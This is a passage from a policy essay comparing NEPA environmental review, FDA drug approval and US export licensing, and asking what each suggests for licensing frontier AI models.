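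Impact statements have grown much longer. State highway departments drafted 423 of them in the summer of 1971, and most ran to fewer than 15 pages. Between 2013 and 2018 the average final statement was 661 pages long, and only 7% met the recommended limit of 150 pages in the regulations, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) notes. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson cite, Forest Service staff acknowledged that they often give the likelihood of litigation more weight than likely environmental impacts when deciding whether a project needs a full statement.

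Bennon and Wilson see the same motive behind the difference between solar farm and highway reviews. Private investors lose money while they wait, so they accept the risk of a suit and finish the review quickly. Highway agencies risk public money, so they can keep revising. But highways differ from solar farms in many other ways, and Bennon and Wilson grant that they cannot separate the effect of funding from that of engineering.

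Defenders of NEPA doubt that environmental review is the main problem. The Center for Progressive Reform concludes that reviews are rarely the primary cause of delay over the life of a project.

This evidence supports the first half of the critics' claim. Opponents sue over a minority of even the largest projects, and they nearly always wait until the agency has made its decision. A suit filed after the decision can't directly explain the 9.6 years that an average new highway spent under review. It is much less certain whether fear of a suit explains those years, because a long review may also reflect a hard problem, a shortage of staff or a change of plan. No study has measured how much of the review time is due to that fear.

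### Why the benefits are harder to count

The length and cost of a delay caused by environmental review can be measured, but there is no similar record of a marsh that survived because an engineer rerouted a road during planning, particularly if the agency dropped the harmful route before publishing a draft.

Bennon and Wilson, who are critical of how the courts apply NEPA, still think it has probably helped the environment. Agencies that must examine damage and compare alternatives will sometimes choose the less damaging one. Many measures of environmental quality have improved since 1970, but nobody can isolate NEPA's contribution because Congress passed the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act in the same period. NEPA also gives the public information it would not otherwise get. Residents can read the draft, propose alternatives and receive a written response before the decision.

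The threat of a suit can also win improvements. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", a huge road tunnel project, signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or offset its effects, partly to stay out of court. These agreements accounted for half of the project's cost. In Los Angeles, opponents of the Century Freeway obtained an injunction in 1972 and settled in 1979 for terms including new housing, at an expected cost of $300 million. The project's original budget was $500 million, and costs had reached about $2.2 billion by the time the road opened in 1993. Such bargains may compensate people for real harm or reward whoever can threaten the longest delay, depending on the case, and the parties often negotiate in private.

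Federal agencies completed 1,776 impact statements in 1976, 577 in 1984 and fewer than 170 a year in the 2010s. Both sides can cite this decline as evidence. Agencies may have stopped proposing destructive projects, but they may also have abandoned useful ones, or trimmed and divided projects to stay below the threshold for a full statement.

### Reform from 2023 to 2026

Congress began with the paperwork, in a 2023 law that set the current deadlines of one year for an assessment and two for a full statement. The law also turned the old page guideline into a statutory limit, though appendices do not count towards it. Agencies can extend the deadlines. If an agency is late, the developer can sue it, but the project does not get automatic approval. The Council on Environmental Quality cautions that many of the statements finished by 2024 were started before the reform, so the faster times of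 recent years are weak evidence of whether the deadlines work.

The changes of 2025 went further, and *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) calls that year the most consequential retrenchment in NEPA's history. In February the Council moved to withdraw the regulations that had guided all federal agencies since 1978, leaving each agency to rely on its own procedures. In May the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over a proposed railway to carry oil out of Utah, and told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of an impact statement. Agencies now have less reason to litigation-proof their statements, because leaving a topic out is less risky. IFP's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* points out that the Court also suggested a flaw in a review need not void the approval.

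The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2025, would have made that suggestion a rule. A judge who found a study flawed could only have sent it back to be fixed within 180 days, while the project continued. Critics objected that the bill treated a technical error the same as a complete failure of analysis.

Congress instead enacted the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. It keeps the same central idea. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) lists the main changes for lawsuits:

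- Opponents have 150 days to sue, where they used to have six years.
- Only those who took part in the public comment period can sue.
- A court that finds a flaw can only return the review to the agency for correction.

The shorter filing period will probably matter least. The Breakthrough Institute found that the first suit typically came less than six months after approval, and even Bookbinder (2026), who opposes the bill in the memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, considers 150 days ample. The limit on remedies removes most of the blocking power that courts had under NEPA. Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that the Act will be almost impossible to enforce against an agency acting in bad faith. Bookbinder also objected that the bill, as introduced, would freeze a project's permit terms even if circumstances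 changed, which would weaken after-the-fact power too.

NEPA now resembles a system of release without approval but with a duty to publish, at least for projects that need no other permit. That may be good enough where a project can still be changed after it starts. But a court order for a better study of a dam comes too late once the valley has flooded, just as an order for new safety tests on a model would come too late once its weights were public.

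The new law should also help to settle whether fear of the courts was the main cause of long reviews. If it was, reviews should become much shorter after agencies rewrite their procedures, which they must do by 1 June 2027. The effect will be hard to isolate, because the bill that Bookbinder analysed also tightened deadlines and exempted more projects from review.

### Impact assessments for algorithms and pauses on data centres

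Proposals for AI have borrowed NEPA's requirement to study impacts more readily than the lawsuits used to enforce it. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst suggested that police forces should publish "algorithmic impact statements", modelled on NEPA's environmental impact statements, before adopting software that predicts crime. The broader idea, called algorithmic impact assessment, is that whoever builds or adopts a system examines the harm it might do before putting it to use, and records the findings.

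Selbst weighed the idea again in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), this time for private companies. He distinguished the aim of making developers deal with harms early from the aim of creating records that help policymakers learn. He expected companies to frustrate the first, at least in the short term, because they hold the information and want to avoid liability and protect their profits. The second can succeed even if companies comply only in part.

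His worry applies more strongly to frontier models. Opponents of a road can walk the route and hire their own biologist, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. In a public comment period, people would therefore be commenting mostly on the developer's own account. If courts could also punish omissions, NEPA's history suggests that developers would write longer documents, but not necessarily more informative ones.

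Local objectors already have some control over AI because frontier models need large data centres, which usually require local planning approval. Residents often object to the noise and the demand for electricity and water. In August 2025 St Charles, Missouri, suspended new data-centre applications for a year. Counties in Georgia and Indiana adopted similar pauses, and in early 2026 legislators in several states, including New York, proposed statewide ones. These measures can slow the growth of computing capacity or move it elsewhere. They apply regardless of which models a data centre will run, and they do not stop a company from releasing a model it has already trained.

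## US drug approval: one agency must say yes

A company cannot lawfully sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so an unapproved drug stays off the market even if nobody objects to it. Opponents of a US road, by contrast, have to persuade a judge to stop it. Economists and doctors have studied the FDA's permission regime for half a century, and people who want to license AI models mention it more often than any other.

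### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA its animal results, a plan for the trial and the written approval of an ethics board, which checks that volunteers will know the risks. If the agency doesn't object within 30 days, the company may start the trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The agency can also stop a running trial with a "clinical hold", which the FDA says lasts until the company has dealt with the problem.

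Human testing has three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a small group of volunteers to find a suitable dose and spot immediate side effects. In Phases II and III, they give it to larger groups of people who have the disease, to see whether it helps them and whether it causes rarer harms. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter Phase I never reach the market.

The company then submits an application with the trial results, details of its factory and a proposed label. Doctors, chemists and statisticians at the FDA write separate assessments, and the agency sometimes asks a panel of outside experts for advice, which it usually follows. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The FDA has generally taken this to mean two convincing Phase III trials, though it often accepts other evidence. Since 1992 it has aimed to decide on standard applications within about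 ten months and priority ones within about six.

After approval, the manufacturer must report side effects. The FDA can require new warnings, restrict distribution, order further studies or take the drug off the market.

| Stage | What the FDA can do | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First trial in humans | Object within 30 days, or stop the trial later | The trial begins |
| Sale | Approve or refuse | The drug stays off the market |
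| After approval | Add warnings, restrict or withdraw | The drug stays on sale |

The default changes from allowing to forbidding as more people are exposed. An early trial involves a few volunteers who have agreed to the risk, so letting it start by default does limited harm if the agency overlooks something. An AI law could similarly require only notice before limited testing but approval before public release. The comparison fails if a model is dangerous to outsiders while it is still in testing.

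### How thalidomide moved the burden of proof

From 1906 the US government could act against contaminated or falsely labelled medicines, but makers did not have to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Congress added that requirement in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people.

In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was weak. She kept returning the application as incomplete, which each time restarted the 60-day review period set by law. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for supposed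 trials, which needed no permission.

Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first sent the application back. She could delay the drug because the company had to supply the evidence, but if she had gone 60 days without acting, the company could have started selling it. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 removed that weakness by requiring explicit approval. They also made companies prove that a drug works and gave the FDA control over human trials.

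After 1962, the new burden of proof gave companies a reason to run good trials, because they could not sell a new drug without one. Before then, running a good trial risked sales that a company could have made without it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that mandatory testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on well-run tests because it needs the results for its decision, and the company has to comply because its income depends on that decision. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company expects to need the agency's approval again and has reason to stay on good terms with it.

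The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had ruled on 3,443 of these products and found nearly a third (1,051) ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

### Drugs that came late or never came

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had done patients more harm than good. Companies introduced about 40 new chemical substances a year as drugs in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He estimated that the number would have stayed near 40 without the law, based on the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs. He also looked for signs that the law had kept out useless drugs. If doctors had often been fooled into prescribing such drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained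 experience with them, but he saw little sign of that. He put the net loss to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that many of the missing ones would have been minor variations on existing drugs. The number also fell in other countries. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which then had no such effectiveness rule. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, something specific to the United States roughly halved it. That is still a large loss, but it means much of the drop Peltzman blamed on the law would have happened anyway. His evidence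 that few drugs were useless is weaker still, given what the FDA found when it reviewed the old ones. Patients often recover without help, so a doctor can prescribe an ineffective drug for years without noticing.

Delay is a false block that eventually ends, but patients can die while they wait. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in Out of Control, uses the example of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that such delays with beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials have little reason to count these deaths, because the public blames them when an approved drug kills someone but rarely notices when a patient dies waiting. Such estimates, however, leave out the people whom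 the same caution protected from drugs like thalidomide.

### How strict the test should be for each disease

The FDA usually asks for a trial result strong enough that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether one threshold suits every disease. They weighed two errors, approving a drug that doesn't work and rejecting one that does, and used US data on the burden of each disease to estimate how much harm each error causes. In simplified form, the expected cost of a decision rule is

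The expected harm of an approval decision is (chance the drug is useless × chance it passes × harm of approving it) + (chance the drug works × chance it fails × harm of rejecting it).

The best threshold makes this sum as small as possible. In Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), an earlier version of the analysis, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, about 11 times the usual 2.5%. Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, so patients lose far more by missing a drug that works than by trying one that fails. For less deadly diseases with good treatments, such as prostate cancer, the best threshold was stricter than 2.5%.

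Suppose a trial is large enough to detect a working drug 80% of the time at the 2.5% threshold. At a 27.9% threshold, the same trial would detect it nearly 99% of the time. The chance of rejecting a working drug falls by about 19 percentage points, while the chance of approving a useless one rises by about 25. If half of all candidate drugs work, the looser threshold is better whenever rejecting a working drug does at least 1.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one.

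The FDA can therefore be too strict for some patients and too lenient for others at the same time. The calculation assumes a fixed mix of candidate drugs, but companies would probably submit weaker drugs if more of them could pass, as Carpenter and Ting's theory of submissions suggests. The calculation also needs a figure for the harm of each error. Burden-of-disease statistics supply one for pancreatic cancer, but nobody has similar statistics for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon.

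### Harm that appears after approval

Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 32% of them had had at least one safety event after approval, HealthDay reported. The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. A drug's first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

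Only three of the 222 products left the market for safety reasons, and a drug with a severe warning can still do far more good than harm, so the 71 approvals should not all be counted as mistakes. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, told The Hospitalist that the announcements also show that the FDA monitors drugs well after approval. But serious risks regularly emerge only in ordinary use, even after three phases of human trials and an expert review.

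Healio (2017) reported that safety events after approval were 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases, and 1.9 times as frequent for drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline. Yet drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as others. The fastest reviews may have been of easy cases, and reviewers who reached the deadline may still have had doubts.

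Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had raised the deadline problem in 2008, when they reported severe safety problems in 14% of drugs approved within two months of a deadline and 3% of others. The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers, and a senior official objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted some mistakes and published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives these as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. About 13 near-deadline drugs therefore had problems, compared with the four or five expected at the lower rate. The near-deadline approvals included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and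 strokes. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, denied to CTV News that the agency approves drugs before it is ready.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) repeated the analysis over a longer period and compared drugs approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. Approvals clustered before deadlines, and the drugs approved then again had more safety problems. The researchers suspect that the problems arise in the last stage of review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out other obvious explanations. After they corrected for both, the link between near-deadline approval and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically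 significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also disputed the 2008 paper.

Downing's team found the same pattern in a separate study, so data errors are a less likely explanation. The pattern doesn't show that deadlines cause unsafe approvals, since difficult drugs may both take longer to review and turn out less safe. Still, the dispute shows a weakness in treating silence as refusal. A drug stays blocked when the FDA misses its target date, but the delay hurts the agency in other ways, and the way the agency is funded makes that harm considerable.

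### Fees, patients and political pressure

Until 1992 taxpayers alone funded drug review, and applications piled up. Congress then let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. Such a bargain is to be expected when a company cannot sell a product until the agency acts. Fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on new drug reviews in 2008, and they now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million.

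A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so paying does not secure approval. The industry's influence comes from the renewal of the fee law, which expires every five years. Before Congress renews it, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explains that Congress has tied renewal to how well the agency meets its deadlines. An agency that was too slow could lose money for staff within a few years, while the harm from a rushed approval might take longer to appear and would be harder to trace. An AI regulator could charge developers and avoid this arrangement if the law fixed the fee permanently and kept the companies out of setting the deadlines.

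Patients push for speed as well. In 1988 more than a thousand people protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental AIDS drugs. The agency responded with accelerated approval, which it formalised in 1992. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but the company must then run another trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better.

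*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 33 later earned ordinary approval, 11 left the market and 8 were still pending. The FDA took some later safety action on 69% of the drugs, usually a new warning, but only two left the market for safety reasons. For people with advanced cancer, getting a drug sooner may justify learning about some of its risks later.

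It depends on companies finishing the later studies, and they have often been slow. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 88% of the 110 new products approved between 2009 and 2012 came with at least one required follow-up study. Carpenter and Ezell cite an analysis of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 31% of their study commitments after five years. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, searched the FDA's warning letters since 2012 and found only one about an overdue study. The FDA replied that it gives companies a chance to correct themselves before it penalises them. The FDA loses its best means of persuasion once a drug is on sale, because the company no longer needs a quick decision from it.

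Accelerated approval drew its heaviest criticism over Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because early results suggested that they would fail. Fuller data then showed that patients on the high dose declined more slowly in one trial, but showed no benefit in the other. In November 2020 none of the 11 members of the FDA's expert panel voted to accept the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Patient groups campaigned for approval, and in June 2021 the FDA granted it through the accelerated route, on the grounds that Aduhelm removed the protein amyloid from the brain. Three panel members resigned. Congressional investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges between the agency and Biogen in one year.

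Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for Aduhelm outside clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. The number of discussions investigators counted does not prove that Biogen captured the agency, since a hard case requires a lot of discussion. But after the evidence on patients failed to convince its own advisers, the FDA judged the drug by whether a protein disappeared instead of whether patients improved. A regulator of AI models could similarly accept a good score on a convenient test in place of evidence about real danger.

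In 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary introduced another fast route, the National Priority Voucher, which promised a decision in one to two months. Companies qualified by serving national priorities such as affordable prices and domestic manufacturing. In RAPS's industry conference report, *DIA*, Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that experts questioned how the agency chose the winners. Companies questioned this too and asked for more openness, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

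The FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers by the time Makary left in May 2026 and has awarded none since (McGovern, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, 2026). The health department says the pilot continues, but *FDA shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program* (The Cancer Letter, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency is phasing it out. The FDA also appears to have paused publishing its rejection letters (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026). It has retreated from some policies that Makary had announced in medical journals (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*).

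It is too early to know whether the voucher drugs are less safe. But the vouchers meant that a political appointee could speed up a review as a favour, for reasons unrelated to the drug's safety or benefit. In Henry and Ottaviani's theory, an announced standard works better than open-ended demands only if the regulator sticks to it. Companies can hardly plan several years of trials around rules that may be dropped when the commissioner leaves.

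### Where AI models differ from drugs

An "FDA for AI" is under discussion again in US politics. In May 2026 a White House adviser floated the idea of approval before release, and the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require it. Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes drug approval workable and whether frontier AI has the same features. They take no position on whether drug approval is worthwhile.

An approved drug contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, so the regulator knows which product it has approved and can pool evidence from thousands of patients. Developers and customers, however, keep changing AI models by retraining them on new data or connecting them to software that lets them act for longer and use more tools. Any such change can make the models more dangerous. Requiring new approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator, but ignoring changes would let a dangerous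 product reach the market under an old licence.

The possible harms of a drug are also fairly well known. Doctors have studied liver damage for generations and know how to measure it. If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers liver failure, the true rate is very probably below one in 1,000. A million harmless answers from a chatbot are much less reassuring, because an attacker will search for the one request that gets past the safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between cases where experts can list the possible harms but cannot estimate their probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and cases where they cannot even complete the list. Regulators ran stress tests before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

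Unlike drugs, which mostly harm the people who take them, a model can harm people who never used it. The danger can also spread across borders, so a strict national rule is less useful if developers can work in a more lenient country. A model can be dangerous even before release because thieves can copy it, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf is harmless. Because of this risk, Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a government should require permission for large training runs as well as for release.

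An AI regulator would also find it harder than the FDA does to see what developers are doing. Drug trials involve hospitals and ethics boards, and insurers generally won't pay for an unapproved drug, while AI companies can run their tests in private and keep the results to themselves. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI. The computing power needed for frontier models helps somewhat, because data-centre operators may be able to detect a large unreported training run.

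Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk the two greatest obstacles, but they believe both could shrink. Governments could start with registration, reporting duties and records of incidents, and use what they learn to standardise the tests. European drug regulators were once laxer than the FDA but moved towards its standards, so lenient countries would not necessarily drag standards down.

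### Arguments for and against an FDA for AI

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), published by the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, makes the case for requiring approval before release. Under current US practice, agencies usually investigate a harm only after journalists, researchers or victims discover it, and the eventual fine may be small enough for a rich company to treat as a business expense. A company that needs approval must do the investigating itself, and being kept off the market costs it far more than a fine. Requiring approval would also generate knowledge that nobody now has reason to produce, including proof that a system works as advertised.

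The institute stops short of calling for a new agency. It thinks the FDA's method suits particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, because an examiner can define success and failure for each use. For the general models underneath, it recommends mandatory documentation and an approach drawn from financial regulation, where regulators monitor risks to the whole system. This is a considerable concession, since most licensing proposals concern those general models. Supporters of a frontier licence can answer that the regulator need not foresee every use, because it could test for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leave hiring tools to other laws. That would make the task smaller, but tests for those dangers are still unreliable.

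The case against AI licensing comes largely from free-market writers. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, written in 2023 by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, argues that no agency could have the expertise to regulate a technology used in every industry. Existing agencies know about cars or medicines and can recall unsafe products. A licence limited to severe dangers largely avoids the objection about expertise, because testing for them takes fairly specific skills. A car-safety agency's recall power also doesn't help with a general model whose weights are already public.

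R Street also expects large companies to help write the rules and then benefit when smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The computing threshold in *Certified Safe* would protect most small firms but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. Carpenter and Ting's theory gives the worry some support, because it holds that short development times favour large firms, and AI models have short development times.

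Drug-style approval may also be too slow for AI. R Street points out that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an assessment could be obsolete before it was finished, and that every required sign-off would give opponents of AI another veto point. Out of Control's sequel to the R Street piece contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. Most of those years go into discovery and trials, so the comparison exaggerates the delay added by the approval decision. Carpenter and Ezell likewise say that the main burden of drug approval comes from the required experiments. But even the FDA's ten-month review would take up most of a model's useful life, so an AI regulator would have to work in weeks and exempt minor updates.

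Out of Control argues that delaying a model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because the model might speed up work across the whole economy. But most users who wait lose only the new model's improvement over the one they already have, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease has no earlier treatment to fall back on. The exception is a model that finds dangerous software flaws before criminals do, for which Out of Control favours giving defenders early access. A permission regime could allow that too, much as the FDA lets some dying patients take unapproved drugs.

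The essay's constitutional objection is harder to answer. AI models produce text, and US courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires official permission before someone speaks. The AI Now Institute also sees this risk and suggests controlling a product's sale rather than its marketing. That may help with paid services, but it would not cover a developer who gives the weights away.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the gradual learning they prefer also has a drawback. US drug law took more than half a century to get from policing labels to requiring proof of effectiveness, and Congress usually acted after people had died. The same path would work for AI if the early accidents were small enough to learn from, but the rules would come too late if the first serious accident were a catastrophe.

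## US export licensing: a licence that several agencies review

Several US government departments review applications for export licences, and any of them can appeal against a decision, ultimately to the President. By contrast, the FDA alone decides whether a new drug can go on sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. These include sensors, chipmaking machines and the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models.

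### When an export needs a licence

Most US exports don't need a licence. Whether one is required depends on the product, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. Exporters look up the product on the Commerce Control List, which gives the reasons for controlling it, and then check whether those reasons apply to the destination. A sensor might go to Canada freely but need a licence for China. Even an ordinary product can need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy.

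Exporting includes more than shipping goods. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country, known as a "deemed export". But BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export, as long as they cannot download it or receive its code, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. On that reading, a company would need a licence to send a controlled model's weights abroad, but not to let foreign customers use the model through an API.

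BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by telling it, in an "is informed" letter, that the export carries an unacceptable risk. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or consult the public first. In August 2022 it sent such letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD about their best AI chips for China, six weeks before it issued a general rule. The power to send these letters is a veto point because the sale is lawful until BIS objects, but from then on the company is under a permission regime.

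### The route from BIS to the President

The procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls*, which President Clinton issued in 1995 to settle how departments share the decision. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress recommended that licensing follow the order, according to PolicyRisk's *Administration of Export Controls*. The current regulation, BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*, keeps the same steps and time limits.

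BIS has nine days to check an application, ask for missing information, and either decide the case itself or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that wants a refusal must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. Under the order, a department that sends no such recommendation in that time is treated as having no objection.

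When the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee. Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, listens to the others and then decides alone. Any department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of more senior officials, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the President. The senior committee and the board decide by majority vote. The military chiefs and the CIA attend the meetings but cannot vote.

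| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Ruling on a disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| First appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Second appeal | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
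| Vote | Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President, who has no deadline. The 90 days don't include time when the applicant is answering questions, officials are checking the foreign buyer or other governments are giving assurances, so a lawful review can last much longer. The exporter still has no licence if BIS misses the deadline.

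An application therefore moves forward if the Defense Department does not respond, but the product stays in the country until BIS approves it. Departments outside Commerce cannot veto an application on their own. They can only force more senior officials to review the case, and they must argue their position again at every level.

If four departments each objected to 70% of dangerous products and 10% of safe ones, like the invented reviewers used earlier, at least one would object to 99% of dangerous products and 34% of safe ones. If a single objection were enough to refuse a licence, a third of safe exports would be blocked. Under the order, an objection only leads to a second review, but that review has to be better than the first. If the departments simply repeated their opinions and a refusal took three votes, they would stop only 65% of dangerous products, fewer than the 70% that one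 reviewer would stop alone.

Appeals are also hard for officials to make. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first, and the head of the department must sign any later ones, each within five days. These requirements discourage trivial objections. They may also discourage serious ones, if a specialist in the Energy Department is worried about a sale but their superiors don't want a quarrel with Commerce.

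### Applications, approvals and the backlog

In fiscal year 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments* gives a denial rate of 2%. BIS returned most of the remaining 13% or so without a decision. For 2025, BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives about 30,500 applications and an average of 62 days, but no overall approval or denial rate.

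BIS put licence applications on hold in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that the agency hoped to return to normal as political appointees arrived. JCtrans reported that by the summer a US official was calling the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. A trade consultant told Marine Link of delays even for sensors, radar and sonar going to Latin America. In the autumn, a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews further.

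Exporters describe much longer waits than the official average. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, surveyed technology exporters in early 2026. Of those who answered, 56% said reviews took more than 180 days on average, and only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. More than half had lost business because of delays. The survey had 31 substantive responses, two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

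Selection explains part of the gap, but the official figure also has a weakness because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. Suppose an agency decides 90 easy cases in 40 days each and leaves ten hard ones untouched for a year. Its average for finished cases is 40 days, but counting the unfinished ones at their current age would raise it to about 73. Those ten cases may be the ones that matter most to the companies and to national security.

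### Is BIS too lax or too slow?

In a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused BIS of slowing licensing "to a trickle" while also letting dangerous buyers obtain technology. She noted that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 and had reportedly refused to add more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. It had also given G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, access to advanced chips without a licence.

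In their annual report, BIS's current leaders accuse the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones. The totals cover different lengths of time, and neither measures how much harm the exports could do. A licence to sell Huawei a part for an old telephone network counts the same as one for a machine that makes advanced chips.

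An 85% approval rate is not good evidence of laxity either. Carpenter and Ting's theory of submissions suggests that companies avoid applying when they expect a refusal, so even a strict regulator can approve most applications. The small number of checks before shipment is more worrying. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks on how foreign buyers used or would use US products, but only 54 took place before shipment, about one for every 565 applications processed that year. Officials have other sources, including intelligence reports, but in most cases nobody visits the buyer before BIS decides.

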